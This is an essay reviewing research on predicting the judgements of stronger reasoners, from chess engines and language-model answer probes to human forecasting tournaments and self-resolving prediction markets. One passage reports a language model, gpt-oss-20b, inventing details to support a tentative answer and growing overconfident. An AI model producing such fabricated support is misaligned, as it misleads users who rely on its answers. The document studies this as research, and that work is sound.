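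### Epistemic efficiency

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as *epistemically efficient* relative to you if you can't predict the direction of its errors. A superintelligent AI may not know how many hydrogen atoms there are in a star, but you shouldn't be able to foresee that it will overestimate the number by 10%, because it could use the same reasoning you did to correct its estimate. The closest existing example is the price of a heavily traded share. Such prices are often wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably predict a month ahead that one will rise or fall by 10%.

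Let *X* be the true value of some quantity and *Y* the target's estimate of it. If the forecaster can't foresee the direction of the target's error, her expectation of *Y* − *X* is zero, so her expectation of *Y* equals her expectation of *X*, which is her own estimate. This is the family doctor's rule again, derived without assuming that the forecaster and the target share a prior. If a forecaster would say 0.6 herself but expects an AI judge's answer to average 0.9, she either needs to revise her 0.6 or doesn't think the judge is efficient relative to her.

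The average alone is too weak a test, because even an expert who always gives the truth a probability of 0.2 can pass it. A useful definition has to rule out errors that the forecaster could foresee either before or after hearing the answer.

Some experts fail the definition and still deserve complete deference. One example is the self-doubting expert, whose credence a forecaster at 0.5 should expect to be 0.55. The expert can't remove this small, foreseeable bias because it isn't sure what its own credence is.

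Arbital calls an agent *instrumentally efficient* relative to you if its strategy always serves its goals at least as well as the best one you can think of. An ordinary player should regard a modern chess program this way. If one of its moves looks like a mistake to her, she has probably misunderstood the position.

Efficiency of either kind lets a forecaster predict by elimination. If she can refute an answer, she can predict that the target won't give it. If she rules out two of four options and guesses between the other two, her chance of predicting the target's answer rises from 25% to 50%. This works only when the target is efficient relative to her on that question, and the target searching for divisors of 8,051 was not.

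Simply assuming efficiency is risky. A reader of Arbital's page offered a short proof that any superintelligence must be efficient. Its premises are that such a system would not knowingly stay biased and that, by definition, it would predict its own remaining errors better than people could. The second premise nearly assumes the conclusion. Another reader objected that most discussion of AI concerns systems smarter than people in some ways, whereas efficiency roughly means being smarter in every way.

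At least some recent language models are clearly not efficient relative to someone who has studied them. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) examined how longer thinking affects models' answers to questions that depend on factual knowledge. One model, gpt-oss-20b, tended to settle on a tentative answer and then make up details to support it. It grew more confident and so answered questions it should have left unanswered. Anyone who knows this can predict that extra thinking will probably make the model overconfident about a fact it doesn't know.

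### Predicting the result of a search

Board games provide the cleanest measurements, because the stronger reasoner can be the same program with time to search. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a Go program with two parts. A neural network takes the board position and immediately gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search guided by the network then explores possible continuations and produces new move probabilities that are usually much better.

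DeepMind trained the network to predict those improved probabilities and the winner of each game. The network thus learned to predict which move the program would choose after searching. After about 40 days and 29 million games, the researchers rated the network with and without search on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning 75% of games. The network alone, always playing its most probable move, reached 3,055. The full program, with five seconds of search per move, reached 5,185.

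If the rating scale is accurate over so large a gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. It was still a strong player, with a rating close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that had beaten the European champion in 2015. One reason for the gap is that whenever the network got better at predicting the search, it also guided the search better, which made the search stronger.

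Silver and colleagues also found that being a stronger player doesn't make a network better at predicting other players. A second network, which they trained on human games, predicted professionals' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within its first day of training.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict a fixed target, the evaluations of Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine. They took positions from 10 million online chess games and gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds per legal move to estimate the chance of winning after it. The network learned to predict these estimates from the position alone, using 15.3 billion examples. To play a game, it rates each legal move once and picks the best, without looking further ahead.

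On the website Lichess, the largest version earned a rating of 2,895 against people, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs its rating was only 2,299, while Stockfish, at the setting the network had learned from, reached 2,713. On 10,000 chess puzzles, the network found the full solution 95.4% of the time and Stockfish 99.8%. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament in which other programs played with and without their search:

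| Program | Playing the network's most probable move | Rating each legal move once | Searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network, and Stockfish | – | 2,299 | 2,711 |

The gaps between the last two columns range from 410 to 480 rating points, so the networks would score about 6% to 9% of the possible points in games against the searching versions. Later networks are stronger. BT4, a Leela network described in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), plays at grandmaster level just by choosing the move it rates most probable.

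Some of the errors that Ruoss and colleagues report occurred because the network lacked information. Its input is only the current position, so it can't tell when a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. It also played indecisively when it was winning easily, because it rated several moves as equally certain to win and had no record of the plan it had been following. But a chess master who reviewed its games also found occasional tactical mistakes, which we would expect from a player who can't calculate ahead.

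In separate tests with smaller networks, the best versions chose the same move as Stockfish in about 63% of positions. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so random guessing would match about 3% of the time. This fits the reading of Vinge's law given above, since the networks predicted most of a much stronger player's moves but missed enough to be weaker.

The researchers also varied how much time Stockfish had per move. A small network matched 62.2% of its moves at 0.05 seconds, and a network trained on its moves at 0.5 seconds matched 63.0% of those. Over that range, giving Stockfish ten times as long did not make its moves harder to predict.

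All these networks learned from a very large number of the target's answers. Producing Stockfish's estimates for the largest training set took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one machine. Nobody trying to predict a future AGI's judgements has any examples of them to learn from.

### Will the answer be right?

Research on language models has made more progress in predicting whether a model will answer correctly than in predicting what it will answer. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) studied how to tell when to trust models such as GPT-4, whose internal probabilities had not been released. Asking GPT-4 how confident it was worked moderately well, but probabilities from a different and often weaker model were a better guide on 9 of 12 sets of questions.

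*Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction* (Yang and colleagues, 2024) reported that smaller models could predict with high accuracy whether a leading model would give a factually correct answer. A larger follow-up, *A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), shows where this works. The researchers fed each question to a small model and trained a simple statistical rule to predict, from the model's internal numerical representation of the question, whether a stronger model would answer correctly. They tried this with fifteen small models, two stronger ones and six sets of questions.

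Success was measured by AUROC, the probability that the predictor gives a higher score to a question the stronger model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing earns 50%. With Llama3-8b as the small model, AUROC was 83.4% on trivia questions and 64.3% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Predictions were worse on questions that need a lot of reasoning, and a predictor trained on one set of questions did poorly on others. Using a larger small model didn't reliably improve predictions. The fit between the small model's way of representing questions and the stronger model's pattern of successes mattered more.

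The predictor may partly be detecting how obscure a question is, which someone can judge without knowing the answer. But obscurity can't fully explain every such result. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used the internal states of reasoning models to predict whether they would solve mathematics problems. The signal appeared within the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of the reasoning and remained after the researchers controlled for difficulty.

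Forecasts like these help someone decide when to rely on a model, but they help less with predicting its answer. A forecaster who learns that the target is 95% likely to be right about whether a number is prime still needs her own view on whether it is prime to predict the target's answer. If the target is instead asked for the number's smallest factor, the 95% figure barely narrows down its answer.

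### What will the answer be?

The best evidence on predicting answers comes from comparing a model's early answers with its later ones. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted models before they began reasoning and again after each sentence of reasoning, and made them answer immediately each time. The table gives the share of questions on which the answer was the same at every interruption. The ranges cover five models, one of them at two levels of effort.

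| Task | Questions on which the answer never changed |
|---|---|
| Choosing one of four options | 50–68% |
| Giving a numerical answer | 8–31% |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% |
| Choosing which software tool to use | 87–99% |

These figures understate how well the first answer predicts the last, because they leave out questions on which a model changed its answer and then changed it back. Even so, the difference between the first two rows is large. The answer a model gives without thinking is usually the one it will give after thinking when there are four options, but often not when the answer is a number. There are more numbers to choose from, and a model usually has to do the calculation to find the right one.

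Difficulty affects how early an answer can be predicted, even when the number of options is the same. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used forced answers and *probes*, small programs that try to read a model's eventual answer from its internal activity. On MMLU questions, both methods could usually predict the final answer from the beginning of the reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, both began close to chance and improved gradually as the model reasoned.

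Boppana and colleagues also compared models of different sizes on the MMLU questions and found that the largest model's answers were the easiest to predict early on. The probes were reading the model's own activity, so this result is not a counterexample to Vinge's law. A more capable model is more likely to reach the right answer to a given question at once, which leaves less for further reasoning to change.

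Smaller models have given less encouraging results. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) used a similar procedure on a much smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 and could not reproduce the early signal. Just before the model first mentioned an option it would later reject, the probe identified that option 79% of the time and the final answer only 30% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. So the probe was mostly picking up what the model was about to write. This probe saw only the latest 64 tokens, which made it weaker than the one Boppana and colleagues used. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped two small models partway through school mathematics problems. After one step of reasoning, the models could correctly answer less than 5% of the problems they eventually solved.

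How early an answer settles also gives some indication of whether it is right. *SanSi* (2026) describes a model that passes each question through the same layers eight times and can revise its answer on every pass. On 56.7% of questions the answer never changed after the first pass, and 82.2% of those answers were correct. Answers that settled later were correct less often. But on questions that three ordinary models had all got wrong, SanSi was correct only 19.8% of the time, even though it settled slightly sooner than on questions that one of them had got right.

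In all these experiments, the weaker reasoner is either an earlier stage of the stronger one or a probe with access to the stronger one's internal activity. A separate forecaster, with different knowledge and no access to that activity, would presumably do worse.

She could do better than copying the early answer if she knew how the target usually changes its mind. The crude chess program that overlooks recaptures is predictable in this way, and *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) found something similar in language models. People who hear that some of the guests have left usually take it to mean that not all of them have, though strictly speaking "some" doesn't exclude "all". After 128 tokens of reasoning, the model EXAONE-Deep accepted the everyday reading in 61.5% of cases, but by the end of its reasoning this had fallen to 17.9%. The rate fell in almost every model the researchers probed.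 Someone who saw only the early reasoning would often predict the wrong answer unless she knew to expect this reversal.

A target's answers to other questions also help to predict its conclusions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred what models believed from some of their responses and used this to predict others, such as decisions from stated probabilities. This worked much better for more capable models. Their responses were more consistent across settings, so the observer needed less information about each new setting. In this respect, a stronger reasoner is easier to predict if it has already answered related questions.

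If the target doesn't exist yet, a forecaster might start from systems that resemble it. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested ways of predicting how often particular models would flip their responses in one behavioural test. The average of the other models' rates correlated at 0.37 with each model's actual rate. Models' predictions of their own behaviour, made after seeing the exact test items, correlated at only 0.20. A correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation between models. The test also measured habits of response, which may be easier or harder to predict than answers to difficult questions.

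## How well have people predicted the judgements of careful evaluators?

The chess networks learned to predict Stockfish from billions of its evaluations. People predicting a human evaluator usually have only a handful of past judgements and whatever they can find out about the question. Few studies have tested how accurate their predictions are. The one that most resembles Gooen's proposal, from 2019, involved one researcher, one book and eight judgements.

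### Predicting one researcher

Part 2 of *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* (2019) describes the project. Elizabeth Van Nostrand is an independent researcher known for "epistemic spot checks", in which she investigates a few of a book's claims to see how far she can trust the rest. She chose 10 claims for the project from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe. One was that Britain's legal climate before the Industrial Revolution favoured industry more than continental Europe's did.

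She first spent three minutes on each claim and recorded an initial estimate. This estimate was a probability distribution rather than a single credence, because she was unsure what she would think after more work. It covered the credences, from 0% to 100%, that she might hold after ten more hours of research.

Nineteen forecasters then predicted what she would say after researching each claim for about 45 minutes. The organisers had recruited them through effective altruism events and other forecasting platforms, and some had track records comparable to those of superforecasters. They could see her first estimates and the current average of everyone's predictions, and they wrote comments explaining their reasoning.

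Finally, the organisers picked 8 of the 10 claims at random and gave her six hours to evaluate them. Nobody knew beforehand which claims she would check, so the forecasters had reason to work on all of them. In principle, the same six hours could support forecasts on a hundred claims.

The average of the forecasters' predictions scored about −0.5 on a version of the logarithmic rule, with the sign reversed so that 0 is a perfect score. The organisers compare this to giving a 70% probability to something that then happens. Van Nostrand's own first estimates scored about −4, which is like giving it 5%. Both comparisons are rough, because the forecasts were whole distributions.

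After three minutes' thought, Van Nostrand was much worse at predicting her own conclusions than a group of forecasters were after several weeks. The difference may have come more from the spread of the predictions than from their direction. A logarithmic scoring rule heavily penalises anyone who gives a narrow range and misses. The organisers suspect that most of the forecasters' advantage came from expressing more uncertainty, and that averaging two or three people's distributions was enough to achieve this. Part 1 of *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* (2019) adds that mixing the forecasts with a flat distribution would have improved them further. If the organisers are right, Van Nostrand mainly underestimated how much her opinion might change.

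Getting a prediction from the 19 forecasters cost about 120% as much as asking Van Nostrand directly would have, counting the value of the participants' time but not the organisers'. Part 1 gives a benefit-cost ratio of about 73%. Together, these figures imply that the forecasters supplied nearly 90% of the information that her own research did. Most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each question, so a smaller group might have done almost as well at a much lower cost. However, one of the best participants was often the first to predict, and later participants may have stayed close to the average they could see.

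After the main run, the organisers repeated a modified version with workers from an online platform. The workers' average forecast also scored about −4. Scored against the centre of Van Nostrand's final estimates, it did worse than her three-minute guesses. But the workers didn't know that she had chosen the claims and would be the one judging them. They also had less time and no experience of forecasting with distributions. Any of these disadvantages could explain their poor score, so it doesn't show how much forecasting skill matters.

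### How much the eight judgements show

The organisers call the project an "exploration", not an experiment. There were so few questions that the 95% confidence intervals for the two groups' accuracy overlapped for most of the run. The organisers doubled the forecasters' payments after seeing the results, because the original scoring had been too harsh. They had earlier run two smaller versions, with about a tenth of the forecasting effort, in which forecasters predicted Van Nostrand's evaluations poorly.

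The most serious problem is that Van Nostrand read some of the forecasters' comments before reaching her conclusions. The organisers had first removed any predictions and general opinions. For example, she saw one forecaster's point that the Civil War and the Glorious Revolution had curbed the monarch's arbitrary power and strengthened the merchants, but not the forecaster's conclusion that the claim about Britain's legal climate seemed "more likely to be true than not".

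A forecaster who found a persuasive source could therefore influence both the group's prediction and the judgement it was trying to predict. Van Nostrand estimated that the comments saved her up to an hour on some questions, so their influence was probably not minor. After settling on her answers, she saw the full comments and predictions and changed nothing. This is some evidence that the forecasters' numbers would not have swayed her, but their sources could already have done so. Letting the evaluator see everyone's evidence is useful for getting good answers, but it makes the forecasters look better at predicting an independent judgement than they were.

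It is also unclear whether the forecasters were predicting Van Nostrand's judgements or just judging the historical claims themselves. A forecaster who knew nothing about her could do well by researching the claim and expecting her to find the same evidence. The organisers didn't ask for the forecasters' own opinions, though they suggest doing so in future. Without those opinions, we can't tell whether anyone noticed a way her conclusions would differ from the truth.

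Her consistency was more encouraging. She spent three more hours on each of two claims, and a week later she reread her notes on the others and gave new answers. The organisers judged her answers highly consistent. If they had varied a lot, nobody could have predicted them accurately. But consistency doesn't show that her answers were correct, and the calculation of the forecasters' value assumed she was unbiased.

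Forecasters might also score well on average but fail on the questions that matter most. Part 1 describes a hypothetical venture capitalist whose forecasters always predict that she will decline to invest. They are right 99 times out of 100, but the exception is the investment that would have made most of her money. Van Nostrand had rated her claims for importance, and her forecasters' accuracy showed no relationship to those ratings, but she evaluated only eight claims, which is too few to rule out a relationship.

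### From quick answers to slow ones

Van Nostrand's three-minute guesses were poor predictions of her own later judgements. Another approach is to collect many people's quick answers and use a program to work out how they relate to slower ones. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and the research organisation Ought, tried this in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018).

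In one task, participants estimated without looking anything up whether one quantity was smaller than another, for example whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. In the other, they judged whether statements by American politicians and journalists were true, and could search the web. Most participants were volunteers who wanted to improve their probability judgements.

| | Comparing quantities | Political statements |
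|---|---|---|
| Time for the quick answer | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Further time for the medium answer | 60 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Further time for the slow answer | 180 seconds | 360 seconds |
| Judgements collected | 18,577 | 7,974 |
| Participants | 619 | 594 |
| Questions | 2,379 | 1,769 |

People's answers often started at 50% and then moved towards 0% or 100%, and quick answers that were already confident were less likely to change. This is roughly what we would expect of people who start out uncertain and then learn something.

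Evans and colleagues then tested how well several algorithms predicted slow answers they had held back. The next table gives the average squared difference between the predicted and actual answers, so lower numbers are better.

| Method | Comparing quantities | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best algorithm | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Same algorithm with most slow answers removed from its training data | 0.114 | 0.127 |
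| Predict that everyone will be certain of the truth | 0.216 | 0.242 |
| Predict people's average answer to true claims, or to false ones | 0.111 | 0.112 |

The best algorithm reduced the error by 29% when people were comparing quantities and by only 10% when they were judging political statements. It combined all the available answers to the same question and ignored both the wording of the question and who was answering, so it would have had no data on a question that nobody had answered yet. In about 80% of the test cases, the researchers had also removed the most obvious clue, the person's own quick answer, so the results don't show how well one person's first reaction predicts their later judgement.

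The last two rows describe imaginary predictors who know the correct answer to every question. One assumes that people will be certain of the correct answer, and does much worse than a predictor who always says 50%, because most people remained unsure even after several minutes. The other allows for people's usual level of doubt, which makes knowing the truth useful. But when people were comparing quantities, the best algorithm, which used other people's answers, did slightly better than this second predictor. Anyone predicting a careful evaluator's credence needs to judge how confident the evaluator will be, as well as which answer is right.

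Evans and colleagues concluded that their data were inadequate for testing how well machines can predict slow judgements. The slow answers were only a little more accurate than the quick ones, partly because people could stop early and several minutes of thought may not help much with such questions. Differences between participants were hard to separate from noise because half of them had answered five questions or fewer, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds were equally skilled at comparing quantities. There were also too few questions for a program to learn from their wording which ones people would find hard.

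They recommend using tasks where more work steadily improves the answers and where an answer contains more information than a single probability. They also wanted to study judgements with no objectively correct answer, so they asked researchers how useful particular machine-learning papers were for their own work, but too few responded. This is unfortunate because a forecaster could not have done that task just by working out the facts.

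### Two groups predicting each other

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, comes closer to testing only how well people predict others' opinions. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. On questions about the years after 2030, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other superforecasters and experts. A payment rule called reciprocal scoring gave them an incentive to do both carefully.

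Superforecasters were better than experts at these predictions overall, according to Hadshar and the institute's post on the tournament's AI forecasts. But their whole advantage came from predicting what other superforecasters thought. The two groups were about equally good at predicting what the experts thought.

The second result is more relevant to predicting a better-informed reasoner. The superforecasters mostly lacked the experts' specialist knowledge, yet they predicted the experts' views about as well as the experts did. They had an unusual opportunity to learn those views, since participants spent four months discussing the questions in teams and writing out their reasons. Their advantage in predicting each other may have a similar explanation, because superforecasters are a fairly small community and many had discussed forecasts together for years.

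Participants who predicted others well also tended to think disaster less likely. The table compares each group's median estimates for AI risk by 2100 with those of the fifth of the group who best predicted other people.

| | All superforecasters | Best-predicting superforecasters | All AI experts | Best-predicting AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
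| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

The last column represents only five people, so this is limited evidence. The pattern also may not reflect better judgement about AI. If people assume that others think much as they do, those whose opinions are close to the superforecasters' will predict the superforecasters well. The experts who predicted best did have estimates closer to the superforecasters' medians than to their fellow experts' medians.

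The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions to be resolved, and finds that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The superforecasters, who had been better at predicting other forecasters, did worse than the experts on AI. They gave a 2.3% probability to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across participants, accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no relationship with beliefs about long-term risk. Hadshar mentions some evidence that people who predict others well also tend to make more accurate short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether that extends to forecasts for 2100.

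Predicting the other group's opinions also didn't lead people to adopt them. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side substantially changed the other's mind in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. If Hanson's analysis of open disagreement applies, a gap that remains after so much discussion probably reflects different priors or biases more than different information.

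### Predicting whether findings will replicate

Researchers have much more data on the related task of predicting whether another team will get the same result when it repeats a published study. These are predictions of findings, not judgements, because the team reports what its data show, whatever its members expected. They are still relevant because a replication is a more careful test of a claim that the forecaster has only read about.

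Suzanne Hoogeveen, Alexandra Sarafoglou and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology to predict whether 27 well-known social science findings would replicate (Social Science Space, *What Does It Mean If the Public is Decent at Predicting Replication?*, 2020). The participants were right 59% of the time, and 67% of the time when the researchers also told them how strong the original evidence was. They were too optimistic, expecting about 75% of findings to replicate, when typically 50% to 60% had done so in large replication projects.

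A much larger American programme collected predictions for about 3,000 papers. One team used surveys and prediction markets, and another used structured group discussions. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compared both teams' predictions with the results of 37 replications. Given one finding that replicated and one that didn't, each method would rate the first as more likely to replicate about 76% of the time. The markets and surveys classified 73% of findings correctly and the discussions 68%. With only 37 cases, each percentage could be off by about 15 points. Three automated systems in the same programme did not predict replications reliably, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

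Much of this success may come from judging how strong the published evidence is. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* found little evidence that 39 researchers could predict the results of 22 new tests, which had no earlier results to assess. The small number of hypotheses and participants may also explain this finding. People predicting an evaluator's judgement have an advantage when they can see a first estimate or some of the evidence she will use, as Van Nostrand's forecasters could.

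In the same American programme, at least five analysts independently examined the original data for each of 100 papers and decided how best to answer the original question. Of their analyses, 74% led to the same conclusion as the paper, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. Nobody had to forecast these judgements, but someone who always predicted that the analyst would agree with the paper would have been right 74% of the time.

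That forecaster would have done much worse at predicting the analysts' numbers. Only 34% of the analyses gave an effect size within 0.05 of the original on a standard scale. Since the analysts had the same data and question, some of this variation must come from choices that even a very knowledgeable forecaster would struggle to foresee. The average of several evaluators' judgements is easier to predict, because their quirks partly cancel out.

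### Conjectures that AI settled in 2026

Mathematics provides a small natural test of a different kind. Mathematicians often say whether they expect a conjecture to be true long before anyone can prove or disprove it, and in 2026 AI settled several famous conjectures. Because a computer-checked proof is correct, predicting what the AI would conclude was the same as predicting whether the conjecture was true.

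The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some easily described ones, all lie on a single line. If it is true, the prime numbers are distributed about as evenly as they could be. Most mathematicians expected it to be true, and computers had checked trillions of zeros without finding an exception. *Sarnak's talk of April 15, 2026* (Knill, 2026), a set of notes, describes the number theorist Peter Sarnak as optimistic about the hypothesis. Seven months later, in November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified it the next day.

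Computer scientists did worse with two of their standard assumptions. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A simple method takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no method could bring the exponent below 2. A similar hypothesis was that no method could bring the exponent below 3 for finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both with an algorithm that Claude discovered.

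We know what experts believed beforehand mainly from how they used the hypotheses. They knew ways of converting 3SUM and the shortest-path problem into other problems, so a fast method for one of those would also solve the originals quickly. Alman and Vassilevska Williams observe that researchers had mostly taken these conversions as evidence that the other problems were hard. The new algorithm solved one of the other problems quickly and, through the conversions, gave faster methods for the originals. People can use an assumption without being very confident of it, so their practice doesn't tell us what probability they would have given the hypotheses.

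The main evidence for the two hypotheses, that nobody had found a faster method, turned out to be weak. In November 2026, Chan, Itakura and colleagues gave another fast method for 3SUM in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*. It takes about five pages and adapts known techniques. Looking for a short argument is much easier after someone has shown that the result is true, but the experts' failure to find a method seems to have reflected where they looked as well as how hard the problem was.

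The size of the experts' error depends on what they were predicting. The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a billion numbers, the change in the 3SUM exponent would by itself save less than 2% of the steps. An expert who had said that the hypothesis was true would have been wrong, even though 2 would have been an almost exact estimate of the best possible exponent.

We can't estimate from these cases how often experts are right about open problems. The same algorithm refuted both computer-science hypotheses, so they are closer to one failure than two. And picking one conjecture that experts got right and one that they got wrong gives a score of one out of two, however often experts are right in general.

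Adding more of the year's famous results would introduce a different bias. In May, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometrical claim open since 1946 (The Decoder, *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*). In July, Alpöge used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a result that Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reported as a milestone. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg, quoted in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, thought this was just what to expect of AI, and distinguished finding one counterexample from proving a general claim. If AI finds counterexamples more easily than proofs, false conjectures will be settled first, and experts who believed them will look like worse predictors than they are. A fair test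 would need a list of conjectures with experts' probabilities, drawn up before anyone knew which ones AI would settle.

Knowing whether experts expect a conjecture to be true also doesn't help much in predicting when someone will settle it. In August 2026, Scientific American reported that Claude had made progress on a related problem about primes, but that the Riemann hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". The proof appeared about three months later.

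## How can forecasters be rewarded when a later judge stands in for the truth?

A computer could check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so anyone who had bet on the hypothesis could have collected their winnings as usual. On most questions that people might want to leave to a better judge, though, the organisers of a forecasting contest will have only the judge's credence to score forecasts against. The judge then becomes the *reference agent*, whose report takes the place of the truth.

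The logarithmic rule extends easily to this case. Let *q* be the forecaster's report and *r* the judge's credence. With the sign reversed, so that higher is better, the organisers pay

*r* × log *q* + (1 − *r*) × log(1 − *q*)

A forecaster's payment is the average of what the ordinary scoring rule would pay if the event happened and what it would pay if it didn't, weighted by the judge's credence in the event. These amounts are negative, but the organisers can add a fixed sum to everyone's payment.

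The forecaster doesn't know *r* in advance, but the formula only multiplies by *r* or 1 − *r*, so her expected payment is the same formula with her expectation of *r* in place of *r*. The spread of the judge's possible answers doesn't affect it. The ordinary rule pays best for reporting one's real credence, and by the same reasoning this one pays best for reporting one's expectation of the judge's credence. If those two numbers are equal, the forecaster maximizes her expected payment by reporting her real credence.

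They are both 0.30 for the family doctor. If she reports that number, her average score is −0.61, compared with −0.64 for 0.20 and −0.63 for 0.40. Scoring her against the truth would give the same averages, but her score would depend more on luck. A report of 0.30 scores −1.20 or −0.36 against the truth, and −0.92 or −0.40 against the specialist's credence of 0.66 or 0.05.

The quadratic rule also rewards people for reporting their expectation of the judge's credence, but absolute error doesn't.

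### Judges who know too little

When the judge lacks the forecaster's information, an honest report no longer earns the highest expected reward. The geologist with the private survey puts the probability at 0.80 but expects her colleague's judgment to average 0.69, so she maximizes her expected reward by reporting 0.69. This gains her only about 0.03, but anyone who uses her report loses part of what her survey showed.

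The organisers could show the judge the forecaster's forecast before it answers. If she is honest and the judge believes her, her expectation of the judge's credence again equals her own credence. However, she can now influence the number that determines her payment.

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) gives an example in which a forecaster earns more by lying. Everyone starts at a probability of 0.5. The first forecaster has a private clue that will move her either to 0.49 or, rarely, to 0.99. The judge sees her report and one further clue, which is almost worthless. Suppose her clue moves her to 0.49. If she reports this honestly, the judge ends up very close to 0.49 and she earns about −0.69. If she reports 0.99 instead, the judge believes her and ends up close to 0.99, and she earns about −0.06. This happens because the rule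 pays more when two confident people agree than when two uncertain people do.

A judge with plenty of other evidence is harder to mislead. The next table extends the example by giving the judge better clues. It shows how much more the first forecaster can expect to earn by lying than by reporting 0.5. An honest report earns her about 0.00 more than reporting 0.5 in every row.

| What the judge learns besides her report | Expected payment for falsely reporting 0.99 |
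|---|---|
| One almost worthless clue | +0.64 |
| Three independent surveys, each right 80% of the time | +0.16 |
| Four such surveys | −0.16 |
| The truth | −1.66 |

With enough independent evidence, the judge will probably discover that 0.99 was wrong, and the forecaster will score badly for the lie. The same evidence means she gains less by shading her forecast towards the view of a judge who doesn't know what she knows. As the judge approaches certainty, the credence she expects it to have approaches her own, whether or not it has her information.

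### Self-resolving prediction markets

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen use this idea to design a market that never needs to learn the truth. It works as follows:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each has some private information, sees all the earlier reports, and reports a probability once.
2. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. Nobody knows in advance who will be last.
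3. The last forecaster becomes the reference agent for the others.
4. The last few forecasters, *k* of them, receive a flat fee.
5. Everyone else receives the score of her own report against the reference agent's, minus the score of the report just before hers. She therefore earns money only by moving the forecast closer to where it ends up.

If the organisers want to score *T* forecasters on average, they can set the closing probability at 1/(*T* + *k*). With *T* = 40 and *k* = 10, the closing probability is 2%, and each forecaster has an 18% chance of receiving the flat fee.

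The last forecaster has no one after her to be scored against, so she receives a flat fee, which leaves her no reason to lie. The forecasters just before her also receive the fee, because they would otherwise be scored against someone who knew only slightly more than they did, as in the first row of the table. Everyone the market does score has at least *k* people after her, each of whom adds independent information.

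Srinivasan and colleagues prove that if *k* is large enough, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest and believes the earlier reports. The number needed depends mainly on how much the least informed forecaster knows. By their formula, if each person has a clue that is right 80% of the time, 21 later forecasters are enough to guarantee that nobody can expect the judge's credence to differ from her own by more than 0.01. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, 149 are enough for the same guarantee. These figures are conservative, and in the table above four surveys were enough to defeat one particular lie.

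The proof makes strong assumptions. Forecasters share a prior, want to maximise their expected payment, update perfectly, and know all this about each other. Their private clues must also be independent given the outcome. For example, once we know whether it will rain tomorrow, learning one person's barometer reading must not help us predict another's. Two people who have read the same newspaper article violate this condition, and adding a hundred more readers of that article would not make the last forecaster a better judge.

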